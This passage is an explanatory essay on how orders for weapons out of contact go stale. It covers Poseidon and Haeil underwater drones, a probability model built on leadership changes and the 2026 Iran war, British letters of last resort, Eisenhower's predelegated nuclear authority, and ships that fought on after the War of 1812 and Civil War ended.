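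No public source establishes whether Poseidon can receive messages while moving, how often it would listen, or whether it could reply. Public sources also don't establish how it would check that an order was genuine or what it would do if it received nothing. Boltenkov's account implies a receiver, but only for a signal that starts the weapon. A signal to stop would probably be harder to deliver, because a vehicle travelling at 60 knots several hundred metres down could drown out an acoustic message with its own noise and would be too deep for ordinary radio.

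Even a well-designed recall system could fail in the war Russia built Poseidon for. Lemmer imagines that the United States has destroyed most of Russia's nuclear arsenal, disabled its satellites and killed its leaders while a Poseidon is still heading for an American city. To recall it, Russia would need a survivor with the authority to cancel the attack, the codes to prove that authority and a working transmitter.

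The two versions of Poseidon also raise different objections to uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish delivery vehicles, such as missiles, from the aircraft and submarines that launch them. Missiles already have no crew, so an uncrewed delivery vehicle is nothing new. A launch platform is supposed to return from patrol, and without a crew, nobody on board has physical control of the warhead. The platform can be programmed to return home when it loses contact, but such measures can fail. In 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone.

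A Poseidon sent directly at a city is effectively a very slow missile. One that waits for orders has most of the risks of an uncrewed platform on patrol, including being found by another country or breaking down with a reactor and a warhead aboard. Its launch would also be ambiguous, because a Poseidon leaving its submarine might be starting an attack or a six-month wait, whereas an enemy that detected a missile launch could reasonably conclude that an attack had begun.

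### Why a government might accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear weapons depends on how secure it feels. A government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from automation and has good reason to avoid accidents. A government that fears losing its weapons or communications in a first strike may accept more risk to make sure it can still retaliate. They contrast this with the United States, where the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

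Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which he said would eventually make Russia's nuclear forces worthless. Poseidon avoids those defences by travelling under water. This could plausibly make war less likely, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate later have less reason to rush to launch missiles on a doubtful warning.

But Poseidon adds little to that assurance, according to Horowitz and colleagues. It can reach only coastal targets, so it cannot threaten missile fields or command bunkers far inland. Russia also has crewed ballistic missile submarines, which can hide at sea and retaliate much faster. Their crews can receive a cancellation until shortly before launch, and the missiles then arrive in less than an hour, which leaves little time for the order to go stale.

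### Is it mainly a psychological weapon?

Some observers doubt Poseidon's military value and conclude that it exists mostly to frighten people. The Barents Observer, the Norwegian newspaper Nilsen writes for, headlined an earlier article with an expert's view that it is "primarily a psychological weapon". AP's *Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025) interpreted Putin's announcement of the reactor test as a message to Donald Trump that Russia would not soften its demands on Ukraine. Geopolitical Monitor says that Russian threats are the only evidence that the system exists.

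That last claim is hard to reconcile with the submarines, the satellite images and the intelligence reports. The more moderate view is persuasive. Lemmer cites the analyst Michael Kofman, who wrote that improving Russia's existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper". Lemmer also cites US studies that cast doubt on the giant waves in Russian propaganda, in which only about 5% of the energy of a shallow underwater explosion went into making waves.

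A weapon built to intimidate can still carry a live warhead. If Russia's aim is fear, it has little reason to explain how recall works, because an enemy unsure whether anyone can stop a Poseidon may be more cautious. But before an armed Poseidon goes to sea, someone has to decide exactly what its software does when no message arrives.

### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea says it has a nuclear-capable underwater drone, Haeil, whose name means "tsunami". According to its state media, the first announced test, in March 2023, lasted 59 hours and 12 minutes and ended with the detonation of a test warhead. A second test that month reportedly lasted 41 hours and 27 minutes and simulated a distance of 600 kilometres. In April, a version called Haeil-2 reportedly ran for 71 hours and 6 minutes to simulate 1,000 kilometres. South Korea's military said North Korea had probably exaggerated or fabricated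 its claims.

The last two runs imply a speed of about eight knots, far below any speed reported for Poseidon. At that speed, Haeil-2 would need three days to travel 1,000 kilometres, nearly as long as a Poseidon would take to cross an ocean at 110 km/h. A Haeil attack on a port in the same region could therefore leave almost as much time for a ceasefire or a change of leader as a Poseidon launched across an ocean. North Korea's accounts of the tests gave times and distances but described no way to recall a Haeil.

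## How quickly do the political facts behind an order change?

The risk of stale orders grows with the time a weapon spends out of contact. The simplest way to put a number on this risk is to treat order-changing events as random, like the mechanical faults described earlier. The chance that at least one has happened is then:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

T is the time without contact, and the change rate, λ, is the average number of order-changing events per unit of time, in the same unit as T. λT is the expected number of these events during that time. The chance that none of them happens is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718.

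Suppose the chance of an event on any one day is 1%. The chance of 30 days in a row without one is then 0.99^30, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one event. The formula does the same calculation with ever shorter slices of time, so that an event can come at any moment. Each extra day lowers the chance of continued quiet, so P rises with mission length T, at first almost in proportion and then more slowly as it approaches 100%.

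### Changes of leader

Britain changed prime minister six times between July 2016 and July 2026. Theresa May replaced David Cameron on 13 July 2016, followed by Boris Johnson, Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and, on 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham. Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, counts seven leaders because Cameron was in office when the period began.

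Six changes in ten years give a rate, λ, of 0.6 a year. Over 30 days, λT is 0.049, so the chance of a change is about 5%. Over 200 days, λT is 0.33 and the chance is 28%. These figures are slightly high because the count begins on the day of a change and the six changes span ten years and a week. Starting the count one day later leaves five changes, a rate of 0.5 a year, and chances of 4% and 24%.

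The changes also came at uneven intervals, which the average doesn't show. Truss was prime minister for 49 days, according to The Political Quarterly. A vessel that sailed on 1 September 2022 for 60 days would have left under Johnson and returned under Sunak, and its software would have had no record of Truss as prime minister.

Most countries change leaders less often than Britain. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The average leader held power for 1,523 days, which implies a λ of about 0.24 changes a year, less than half the British rate. At that rate, the chance of a change is 2% over 30 days and 12% over 200 days.

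Archigos also shows that a constant rate fits real politics imperfectly. If every leader faced the same daily risk of losing office, half would be gone within 1,056 days and one in twenty within 78. In the data, half were gone within 729 days and one in twenty within three weeks, while a few ruled for decades. A planner would therefore need a country-specific rate. Even then, the dataset does not exactly record political authority as defined here, because it lists whoever effectively held power, with or without the legal title.

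A new leader may also leave an order unchanged. The CHISOLS dataset (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) identifies leadership changes in which the new leader depends on different groups in society from the last one. In Britain, a change of governing party is a rough substitute for that test, and only one of the six leadership changes, from Sunak to Starmer in 2024, met it. Counting that change alone gives a λ of 0.1 a year and a 5% chance of such a change over 200 days. However, all six changed the authority behind an order, whether or not its content changed.

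Some evidence suggests that a new leader matters even when the ruling party stays the same. Goemans and his co-authors studied 122 repeated international crises compiled by another researcher. A previous settlement made the state that reopened a dispute more likely to comply or compromise, but only if the leader from the earlier crisis was still in charge. New leaders tended to disregard the settlement.

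### The Iran war of 2026

In wartime, policy can change many times under one leader. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and over the next five months Washington repeatedly changed what its forces could do at sea. Most of the dates below come from Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). The blockade dates come from a US Central Command statement in Xinhua's *U.S. Central Command to resume Iran port blockade on Tuesday* (2026). The rules of engagement are secret, so the last column is inferred from public announcements.

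| Date | Event | Likely effect on US orders at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The US and Israel strike Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. | Attacks on Iranian forces begin. |
| 8 March | Iran names his son Mojtaba as successor. | None |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins. | **Change 1:** stop attacking Iranian forces. |
| 13 April | The US blockades Iranian ports after talks fail. | **Change 2:** stop merchant ships using those ports. |
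| 23 April | President Trump tells the Navy to destroy Iranian boats laying mines. | **Change 3:** attack minelayers despite the ceasefire. |
| 17–18 June | The two governments sign a framework agreement, and the blockade ends. | **Change 4:** let merchant ships through. |
| 8 July | After new strikes, Trump declares the ceasefire over. | **Change 5:** attacks on Iranian forces resume. |
| 14 July | The US resumes the blockade. | **Change 6:** stop merchant ships again. |

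Even the dates vary with the source and the time zone. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) puts the ceasefire on 7 April, because it was still the evening of the 7th in Washington when the 8th began in Iran. It also puts the signing of the agreement on 17 June, a day earlier than Xinhua does. Pakistan had announced the deal on 14 June, but the blockade continued until the 18th, so a vessel that stopped enforcing it when the deal was announced would have stopped four days early.

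The count leaves out several shorter reversals, which would raise the rate. In March Trump threatened to hit Iran's energy infrastructure within 48 hours, then postponed the attack twice. In May he launched an escort operation for merchant ships and later suspended it. American forces struck Iran again on 26 June, while the agreement was in force, and RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported a new halt shortly afterwards.

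Six changes in the 181 days to 28 August work out at about 12 a year, 20 times the British rate for prime ministers.

| What changes | λ per year | 10 days | 30 days | 90 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, Archigos average | 0.24 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Leader, Britain 2016–2026 | 0.6 | 2% | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| US orders at sea, Iran war | 12 | 28% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

An order was as likely to go stale during ten days out of contact in this war as during 200 days of turnover in British leadership. Trump was president throughout, so counting changes of American leader would give zero. In wartime, an order is much more likely to go stale because the person who gave it has changed course than because that person has left office.

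The war also changed Iran's leadership. Ali Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989, so an estimate of λ based on his tenure would have been close to zero. He died on the first day, and Iran took eight days to name a successor. During that time, any Iranian vessel that had been out of contact since before his death still held orders issued under him.

### What a vessel would have missed

If an American uncrewed submarine sailed with its orders and received no messages until it returned, the number of political changes it missed would depend heavily on when it sailed.

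| Departure | Missed in 30 days | Missed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | None | 3: ceasefire, blockade, minelayer order |
| 1 April | 3: ceasefire, blockade, minelayer order | 4: the same three, then the June agreement |
| 1 May | None | 3: June agreement, end of ceasefire, renewed blockade |

The same count can be repeated for every departure date from 28 February that would bring the vessel home by 28 August. Of the 152 possible 30-day missions, 101 (about two-thirds) would have missed at least one change, and 19 would have missed three. Every 90-day mission would have missed three or four.

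Central Command reported that its forces disabled nine ships that defied the first blockade. An uncrewed vessel that missed the change in orders and kept enforcing that blockade between 18 June and 14 July could easily have fired on merchant ships that the United States had just agreed to let through.

The formula's 63% for a 30-day mission is close to the two-thirds in the actual count, but this is weak support for the model because λ comes from the same six events. With only six events, the estimate of λ is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 changes a year, which puts the 30-day risk between roughly 30% and 90%. The figures are good enough to show that the wartime rate was far above the peacetime one, but not to predict the rate in the next war.

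### Which changes affect which order?

Most changes affect only some orders. If a fraction p of them matters to a particular order, the relevant rate is pλ. Of the six changes in the Iran war, two (the ceasefire and its end) directly affected an order to attack Iranian warships. Three concerned merchant ships, and one concerned minelayers. For the order to attack warships, p is one-third, so the rate falls from 12 a year to 4, and the chance of missing a relevant change in 30 days falls from 63% to 28%. Narrow orders go stale less often than broad ones, which is an argument for giving a weapon one task instead of several.

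A later event can also reverse an earlier one. A vessel that sailed on 1 April with orders to attack Iranian warships would have held stale orders from 8 April to 8 July. After that its orders would have matched policy again, although it had received no new message. P, the chance that something has changed since the last contact, is therefore higher than the chance that the orders are wrong at a given moment. If policy flips between "attack" and "don't attack" at rate λ, the orders are wrong after an odd number of flips, which has probability (1 − e^(−2λT))/2. At four flips a year this gives 24% after 30 days, compared with 28% for P. After a very long silence it approaches 50%, and the orders are then no better than chance as a guide to current policy.

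Real policy changes are often less clear than a switch from one position to its opposite. For example, an 11 July report by Holland and Alashray (2026) was headlined *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. Someone at headquarters would have had to decide what that meant for a vessel already at sea, because the formula cannot make that decision.

### Crises and calendars

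The constant rate fits the timing of the changes worst, because they came in clusters. Three of the six fell within 15 days in April and the other three within 26 days in June and July, with 56 days between the two groups. A rate of 12 a year is therefore too low for the middle of April and too high for most of May. The pace slowed after the second group. The United States was still enforcing the blockade in early December, nearly five months after it resumed, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

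Some changes also have a date that is known in advance. Starmer announced his resignation in June, and Burnham spent weeks as leader-in-waiting before taking over. The April ceasefire was originally due to last two weeks, and the June agreement set a 60-day limit for negotiations. Commanders who know such a date can schedule an update window just after it, or make the permission to attack expire just before it. Iran's commanders could not have done either for the opening strikes of 28 February, because they had no date to plan around.

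Clustering matters most because governments are most likely to send out armed vessels during crises, when the political facts change fastest. A country might have a λ of 0.6 for nine-tenths of the time and 12 during crises, which take up the remaining tenth. The long-run average is then 1.74 changes a year, and the formula gives a 13% risk for a 30-day mission. If missions left on random dates, the true risk would be a little lower, about 11%, because the changes bunch together and most missions would miss the bunches. During a crisis, however, the risk is 63%, so planners who relied on the long-run average would underestimate it by a factor of almost five.

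## What happens when a leader changes while forces are out of contact?

Britain has had a missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. A new prime minister therefore takes office while one crew is already at sea, with the previous prime minister's instructions for nuclear war in the submarine's safe. American presidents have similarly inherited standing nuclear orders. According to Iran's foreign minister, some Iranian units were still fighting in March 2026 on instructions they had received before they became isolated from headquarters.

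### Britain's letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, a British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each Vanguard-class submarine. Each letter applies only if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British state and left nobody alive with authority to decide what to do. On board, the letter stays sealed in a small safe inside a larger one. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

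The historian Peter Hennessy lists four usual options for the prime minister, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*. The prime minister can order the captain to retaliate, order the captain not to retaliate, put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or leave the decision to the captain. Only this last option amounts to predelegation (advance authority for subordinates to use force).

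In July 2026, tompashby reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence holds no documents that show whether this list is right. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, came closest to revealing his choice when he said in an interview that he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary.

A captain cannot open the prime minister's letter just because the radio has gone quiet. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes a declassified briefing that officials wrote in 1983 in case Margaret Thatcher lost that year's election. Under the rules it describes, a captain who saw signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or who heard no naval broadcasts for four hours, had to open an envelope from the commander of the fleet. The instructions inside set out when to open a second envelope,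 which held the letter.

The present rules are secret, but John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the process as long and exhaustive in *United Kingdom* (2019). One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The BBC closed the station's long-wave service in summer 2026, and public accounts do not explain what submarines listen for now.

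### The boat already at sea

Nobody can deliver a new handwritten letter to a submarine hiding in the deep ocean. The Jersey Evening Post reports that the old prime minister's instructions stay in force until the new letters arrive, particularly aboard the submarine on patrol. This is hard to reconcile with the 1983 briefing, which told the incoming prime minister that Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative".

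A radio message could resolve the conflict. Gower describes a communications system that can send a patrolling submarine new targets, a change of readiness or an order to fire. An order to ignore the letter in the safe should be no harder to send. Sending a new letter by radio would be more awkward, because the people who encoded and decoded it might learn a decision that only the prime minister is supposed to know.

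The government will not say whether it does either. In a parliamentary question in November 2015, David Cameron was asked when he had sent the submarine at sea a message superseding Gordon Brown's. He confirmed only that writing the letters is one of a new prime minister's first acts (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Missiles*, 2015). In July 2019, six days before Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May, someone asked how a new letter reaches a submarine on patrol. The Ministry of Defence (2019) replied that it held relevant information but would not release it, because adversaries would want to know how orders reach the submarines.

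That spring, Commodore Bob Anstey told visiting journalists that "there are contingency plans" for a change of prime minister during a patrol, according to Sengupta in *Gavin Williamson tours top secret nuclear base hours before being sacked*. Those plans could involve cancelling the old letter, replacing it or leaving it in force.

The Naval Gazing blog post *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) claims, without giving a source, that Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 because one submarine had sailed shortly before he took office and still carried John Major's letter. A boat was certainly on patrol when Blair became prime minister, and it would have left port with Major's letter. Blair also took some time to write his own letter, according to Robin Butler, the cabinet secretary who briefed both men.

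The irritation is harder to confirm. Lord Guthrie, who briefed Blair on nuclear weapons, remembered that Blair "went quite quiet". Blair called signing the letters "surreal" in an interview reported by the New Statesman (2017). Neither remark is about Major's letter.

### How long an old letter can last

The navy does not publish how long its patrols last. Naval Gazing puts patrols in 2022 at about 130 days, and later reports put some at more than 200. In Depth, a newsletter for submariners, explained that a 2025 issue was late partly because a missile submarine had just returned from "a very long Patrol".

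The table assumes that one boat relieves another at regular intervals, that the prime minister can change at any point in a patrol, and that nobody cancels the old letter by radio.

| | 130-day patrols | 200-day patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Average time an old letter stays at sea after a change | 65 days | 100 days |
| Chance that a boat sailed during Liz Truss's 49 days in office | 38% | 25% |
| Latest return of a boat with Keir Starmer's letter | 26 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |

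Truss therefore probably never had a letter at sea. Even the 38% is a little high, because she needed time to write the letters and have them delivered.

The last row assumes that a boat left on 19 July 2026, the day before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. On a 200-day patrol, it would still be at sea in early December, carrying Starmer's instructions more than four months after he left office.

An old letter matters most when the two leaders disagree. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the Labour Party into the 2019 election, had said publicly that he would not authorise the use of nuclear weapons. If he had won, the submarine on patrol would still have carried Johnson's letter, which may have ordered the captain to retaliate. Such an order would have been stale in both senses, since Johnson would no longer have had the authority to give it and Corbyn would have opposed it.

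### Why a radio order overrides the letter

Only the prime minister can order a British nuclear launch, Gower writes, though in a crisis the prime minister may name deputies to take over if he or she dies. The letter applies only when none of these people can give an order. If Burnham is alive and can reach the submarine, its crew follows his authenticated message, whatever Starmer wrote. Starmer's letter would apply only if an attack killed Burnham and everyone entitled to act for him before the submarine came home or received a cancellation.

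British planners have worked to make that unlikely. The 1983 briefing describes two nuclear deputies, one in Whitehall and one at fleet headquarters, and groups of ministers who could disperse around the country before an attack. If London was destroyed, the most senior surviving minister would take control of the submarines. Orders now travel by several radio paths, and Gower says at least one can survive a devastating attack.

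A new letter may therefore take 200 days to reach the submarine, but a radio order can arrive as soon as the crew is listening. Crews once had to listen continuously. Britain's missiles are now at several days' notice to fire, and crews practise continuous reception for only part of each patrol.

Gower also explains that officials would advise a prime minister who had any doubt to hold back a firing order until the last safe moment rather than send it early and rely on a second message to cancel it. Nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch, and a cancellation might not reach the submarine in time. Commanders who load an attack order into an uncrewed submarine, however, have to give it weeks early and rely on a later message to cancel it.

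The crew is a further check on stale orders, though it could also refuse a valid one. Anstey said that commanders cannot keep news of world events from the crew, so a captain would probably know that the letter's author had left office. Neil Lamont, another senior submariner, told Sengupta that a crew would question an attack order that made no sense. Rob Forsyth, who served on Polaris missile submarines in the Cold War, agreed privately with his captain that they would not automatically obey an order to fire first. Gower condemned this as insubordination, arguing that officers had no right to overrule an elected government's policy.

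In the 1980s, Britain predelegated nuclear authority to one commander, the head of RAF Strike Command. He could order retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach anyone with political authority. His bombers had to take off to survive, and then had only a few hours of fuel. According to the 1983 briefing, the fleet's commander had no such power because his submarines were safe under water and could wait. By that reasoning, a long-endurance uncrewed submarine needs less advance authority than a bomber, because it too can wait for an order.

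### Eisenhower's standing orders

President Dwight Eisenhower faced the bomber problem on a larger scale, because a Soviet attack might kill him, or leave no time to find him, before he could order a response. In 1956 he gave American air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions to senior commanders in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) sets out this chronology from declassified documents.

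The instructions gave commanders different powers for different attacks. Commanders could fire on incoming bombers, or on a submarine about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. After a Soviet attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a commander first had to make every effort, short of losing his own command, to reach the president. If that failed and the United States itself was under attack, the head of Strategic Air Command could order strikes on Soviet territory. If only American forces overseas were under attack, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against the Soviet Union.

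Eisenhower worried about loose wording in his instructions and tightened the text himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that a commander's authority to use nuclear weapons lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a lawful successor. An uncrewed weapon's orders could sensibly include a similar limit, but this one ended a commander's authority only in a particular emergency. The instructions themselves had no expiry date and remained in force when Eisenhower left office.

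John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. That month his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. McNamara thought only the president should decide whether to launch.

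Lyndon Johnson inherited the instructions when Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. McNamara, despite his earlier doubts, recommended an updated version, which Johnson approved on 26 March 1964. For the four months in between, Johnson had not formally approved the orders that forces would follow in a war if he were dead or missing. He understood the new version to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

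The 1964 review also left the succession in doubt. According to a military aide's notes of a briefing that month, power would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara. The country had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law, so a commander who followed the notes could have obeyed McNamara instead of the Speaker.

### What Furtherance ordered

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* reproduces the record of Defense Secretary Clark Clifford describing them to Johnson on 14 October 1968. If an enemy attacked the United States and the president was dead or missing, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) adds that this applied even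 if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible.

Clifford recommended three changes:

- Commanders could respond against one country instead of both, and could limit the response to fit a small or accidental attack.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would receive two documents instead of one. The second summarised American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

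Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old version, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

The orders had gone stale even though the commanders who held them were on land and had working telephones. Eisenhower's text referred to "Sino-Soviet forces", but by 1968 the Soviet Union and China were openly hostile to each other. Since the early 1960s, the main American war plan had let a president spare China. The 1964 instructions apparently had no such provision, so commanders acting after a president's death would have had less freedom to do this than the president had.

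Secrecy probably helped the old wording survive. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions, and even people writing top-secret studies of American command systems could not freely discuss them. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Officials exchanged papers about Furtherance between 1965 and 1967, but the instructions did not change until 1968.

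Changing American commanders' nuclear orders took weeks. Clifford proposed the revision on 25 September and President Johnson approved it on 15 October, but the commanders did not receive their briefings until 4 November. The new orders took effect after that, on a date that is still secret, so for at least 20 days the commanders held orders that Johnson had already replaced.

The briefings also came one day before Americans elected Richard Nixon, so Johnson's revised orders soon passed to him. Johnson's staff left the papers for Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, but Burr found no record of whether Nixon changed anything.

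### Iran after Khamenei

On 1 March 2026, the day after Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that some military units had become "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting only on general instructions given in advance. Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that an attack on Oman, a neighbour that had mediated between Iran and the United States, was "not our choice", and that the government had already told its forces to choose their targets carefully.

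Iran had prepared for its units to fight alone. In 2003 the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, watched the United States defeat Iraq's highly centralised military in a few weeks. They responded with a doctrine called "mosaic defence" and, in 2008, reorganised around 31 provincial commands. Each was meant to keep fighting with its own forces if an enemy destroyed headquarters or cut communications. This meant an attacker could not end the war by killing the leadership, but Iran's surviving leaders might also struggle to stop their own units.

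Iran's first salvos looked too coordinated for isolated units, which is a reason to doubt Araghchi. The mosaic doctrine was also designed mainly to resist a ground invasion. Most of the Guards' long-range missiles belong to a separate branch with its own chain of command, so the doctrine does not prove that missile crews could choose their own targets. Araghchi also had an obvious diplomatic motive to say that units outside his government's control had attacked Oman.

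But units with the same target list and timetable could launch together without communicating. They could also have been in contact on 28 February and lost it after a day of bombing. Their later actions would be better evidence of whether they were cut off, because isolated units could follow a shared plan for the first wave but would find it much harder to switch targets or pause at the same time when the government changed its mind.

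Araghchi's claim is plausible for some units, but on this evidence it does not explain the whole Iranian response. It is also unclear whether the attack on Oman followed a stale order. Iran's government still wanted to fight on 1 March, so its general intent had not changed. The instructions may have been too broad from the start if they let units attack any American-linked target in the region. Khamenei's death changed the authority behind the instructions, but it did not necessarily change whether his government wanted Oman attacked.

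### Who could revise the orders, and how soon?

| Orders | Who could revise them | Main cause of delay | How long old orders could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| British sealed letter | The new prime minister | Nobody can deliver paper to a submarine on patrol | Up to 130–200 days, unless a radio message cancels it |
| American Furtherance instructions | The president | Secrecy, neglect and staff work | Four years before the 1968 revision, then at least 20 days after approval |
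| Iranian advance instructions | A temporary council, then Mojtaba Khamenei from 8 March | Damaged communications | Until each unit regained contact; no dates are public |

When Iran's leader dies, the constitution gives his powers to a temporary council of three. That council needs the approval of three-quarters of the Expediency Council for some decisions, including declarations of war and peace. In the eight days before Mojtaba Khamenei took over, Iran could therefore issue ordinary military orders more easily than it could formally end the war. Either kind of order could affect only the units that received it.

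Britain's custom has one clear advantage over the American practice. A new prime minister has to write a letter, and so at least has to think about the decision. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's orders in force by doing nothing. A new leader could leave an uncrewed submarine's orders in force the same way, especially if the submarine belongs to a secret programme and the leader doesn't know it is at sea.

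The time a weapon spends under stale orders includes however long headquarters takes to notice the problem, agree on new orders and send them, as well as the wait for the weapon's next contact. Better radio would not have shortened the American delay of 1968, when the Pentagon took 20 days to get from Johnson's approval to the commanders' briefings. In the invented case of State A, headquarters had a recall ready on day 20, eight days after the ceasefire. If it had taken 20 days instead, the recall would have been ready on day 32. The submarine would have listened for orders on days 20 and 30, heard nothing about the ceasefire, and remained free to attack until its permission expired.

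## What happened when wars ended before ships at sea heard of it?

When British and American negotiators made peace at Ghent on 24 December 1814, they knew that some captains would go on fighting for months because nobody could reach them. The treaty's second article, reproduced in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, required both governments to send out orders to stop fighting as soon as they had ratified it. It also allowed a set number of days for the news to reach each part of the world. A captor could keep a ship taken within that time but had to return one taken later.

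| Where the capture took place | Days after ratification |
|---|---|
| Off North America, from 23° to 50° north and out to 36° west | 12 |
| The rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 |
| The South Atlantic, down to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 |
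| Everywhere else in the world | 120 |

Each figure is in effect an estimate of the longest contact interval in those waters. Both governments agreed to treat stale orders as nobody's fault during that interval. The owners of captured ships bore the loss. A merchant who lost a vessel off New York on day 11, for example, had no claim to it. Under the article, only the date and place of capture mattered, so nobody had to establish what a captain had heard.

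The Treaty of Ghent's time limits for captures at sea ran from ratification, not signing. Under its first article, the fighting was also to stop only once both sides had ratified, which they did on 17 February 1815. So when soldiers who hadn't heard of the treaty fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January, their orders were still valid. The National Archives nonetheless describes the battle as coming after the official peace.

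Three American naval victories did come after ratification, and the schedule treats them differently.

| Date (1815) | Capture | Days since ratification | Days allowed there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | USS Constitution takes HMS Cyane and HMS Levant near Madeira | 3 | 30 | The Americans kept Cyane. The British retook Levant on 11 March, also within the 30 days. |
| 23 March | USS Hornet takes HMS Penguin off Tristan da Cunha | 34 | 90 | The Americans sank the damaged Penguin and owed nothing for it. |
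| 30 June | USS Peacock takes the brig Nautilus in the Sunda Strait | 133 | 90 | The Americans gave Nautilus back the next day. |

### Peacock and Nautilus

Peacock, a 22-gun sloop under Lewis Warrington, had left New York in January to raid British trade in the Indian Ocean. On 30 June it was off Anyer, on the coast of Java, flying British colours as a disguise. Nautilus, a much smaller East India Company vessel, was sailing the other way. The USS Constitution Museum (2015) recounts that Nautilus's commander, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, had just received official confirmation of the peace and sent a boat across with the news. A second boat came out from the shore, and Warrington's crew took the men from both boats prisoner.

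The two sides disagreed about what happened next. The British historian William James printed letters and sworn statements from both in *Naval Occurrences Between Great Britain and America*. A harbour official named Macgregor, who had come in the boat from shore, swore that more than a quarter of an hour before the firing began, he told Peacock's first lieutenant and purser that both countries had ratified the peace. The purser answered that he did not know how they could avoid "a little brush". Boyce wrote that he then called across the water that he had the peace proclamation on board.

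Warrington admitted that Boyce had asked whether he knew of the peace. In his report that November, he said he had taken the question for a trick to let the brig reach the protection of a nearby fort. He told Boyce to lower his flag as a sign that the peace was real, and opened fire when Boyce refused. Six men on Nautilus died in the action. The first lieutenant died of his wound in December, and Boyce lost a leg.

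James detested Warrington, and his book is closer to a prosecution than a history, but two of his points hold even if we distrust him. The fort was five miles away and Boyce had stopped his ship, which suggests he was not fleeing. Warrington also had little to lose by waiting, because he could have kept the weaker brig under his guns while someone fetched the proclamation. The US Navy's own account, Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) I*, also gives a suspected ruse as his reason. That suspicion was not absurd, since captains often used deception and he was flying a false flag himself, but he did not check the claim when he could have done so at little risk.

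The treaty's schedule didn't support him either. Anyer is about six degrees south of the equator, where the 90-day period had ended on 18 May. Even the longest period in the treaty, 120 days, had ended on 17 June.

The next day Warrington returned the brig and wrote to Macgregor that he felt "bound to desist from hostilities". An American court of inquiry cleared him of wrongdoing. In 1820 Congress agreed to compensate insurers in Calcutta for two merchant ships that Peacock had captured on the same cruise, also after the war had ended.

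### Shenandoah and the whalers

Fifty years later, James Waddell commanded CSS Shenandoah, a Confederate warship that hunted American merchant ships in the Pacific during the Civil War. General Robert E. Lee surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April 1865. Waddell reached the Bering Sea in June and found the American whaling fleet there. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*, his crew, unaware that the war was over, sank 24 merchant ships that month.

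"Unaware" is too generous, because bad news reached Waddell several times.

- **22 June:** A captured whaling captain told Shenandoah's officers that someone had assassinated President Lincoln. Emerging Civil War's *The Final Gun* (2015) quotes the first lieutenant, William Whittle, who was certain that nobody "from our side" had done it.
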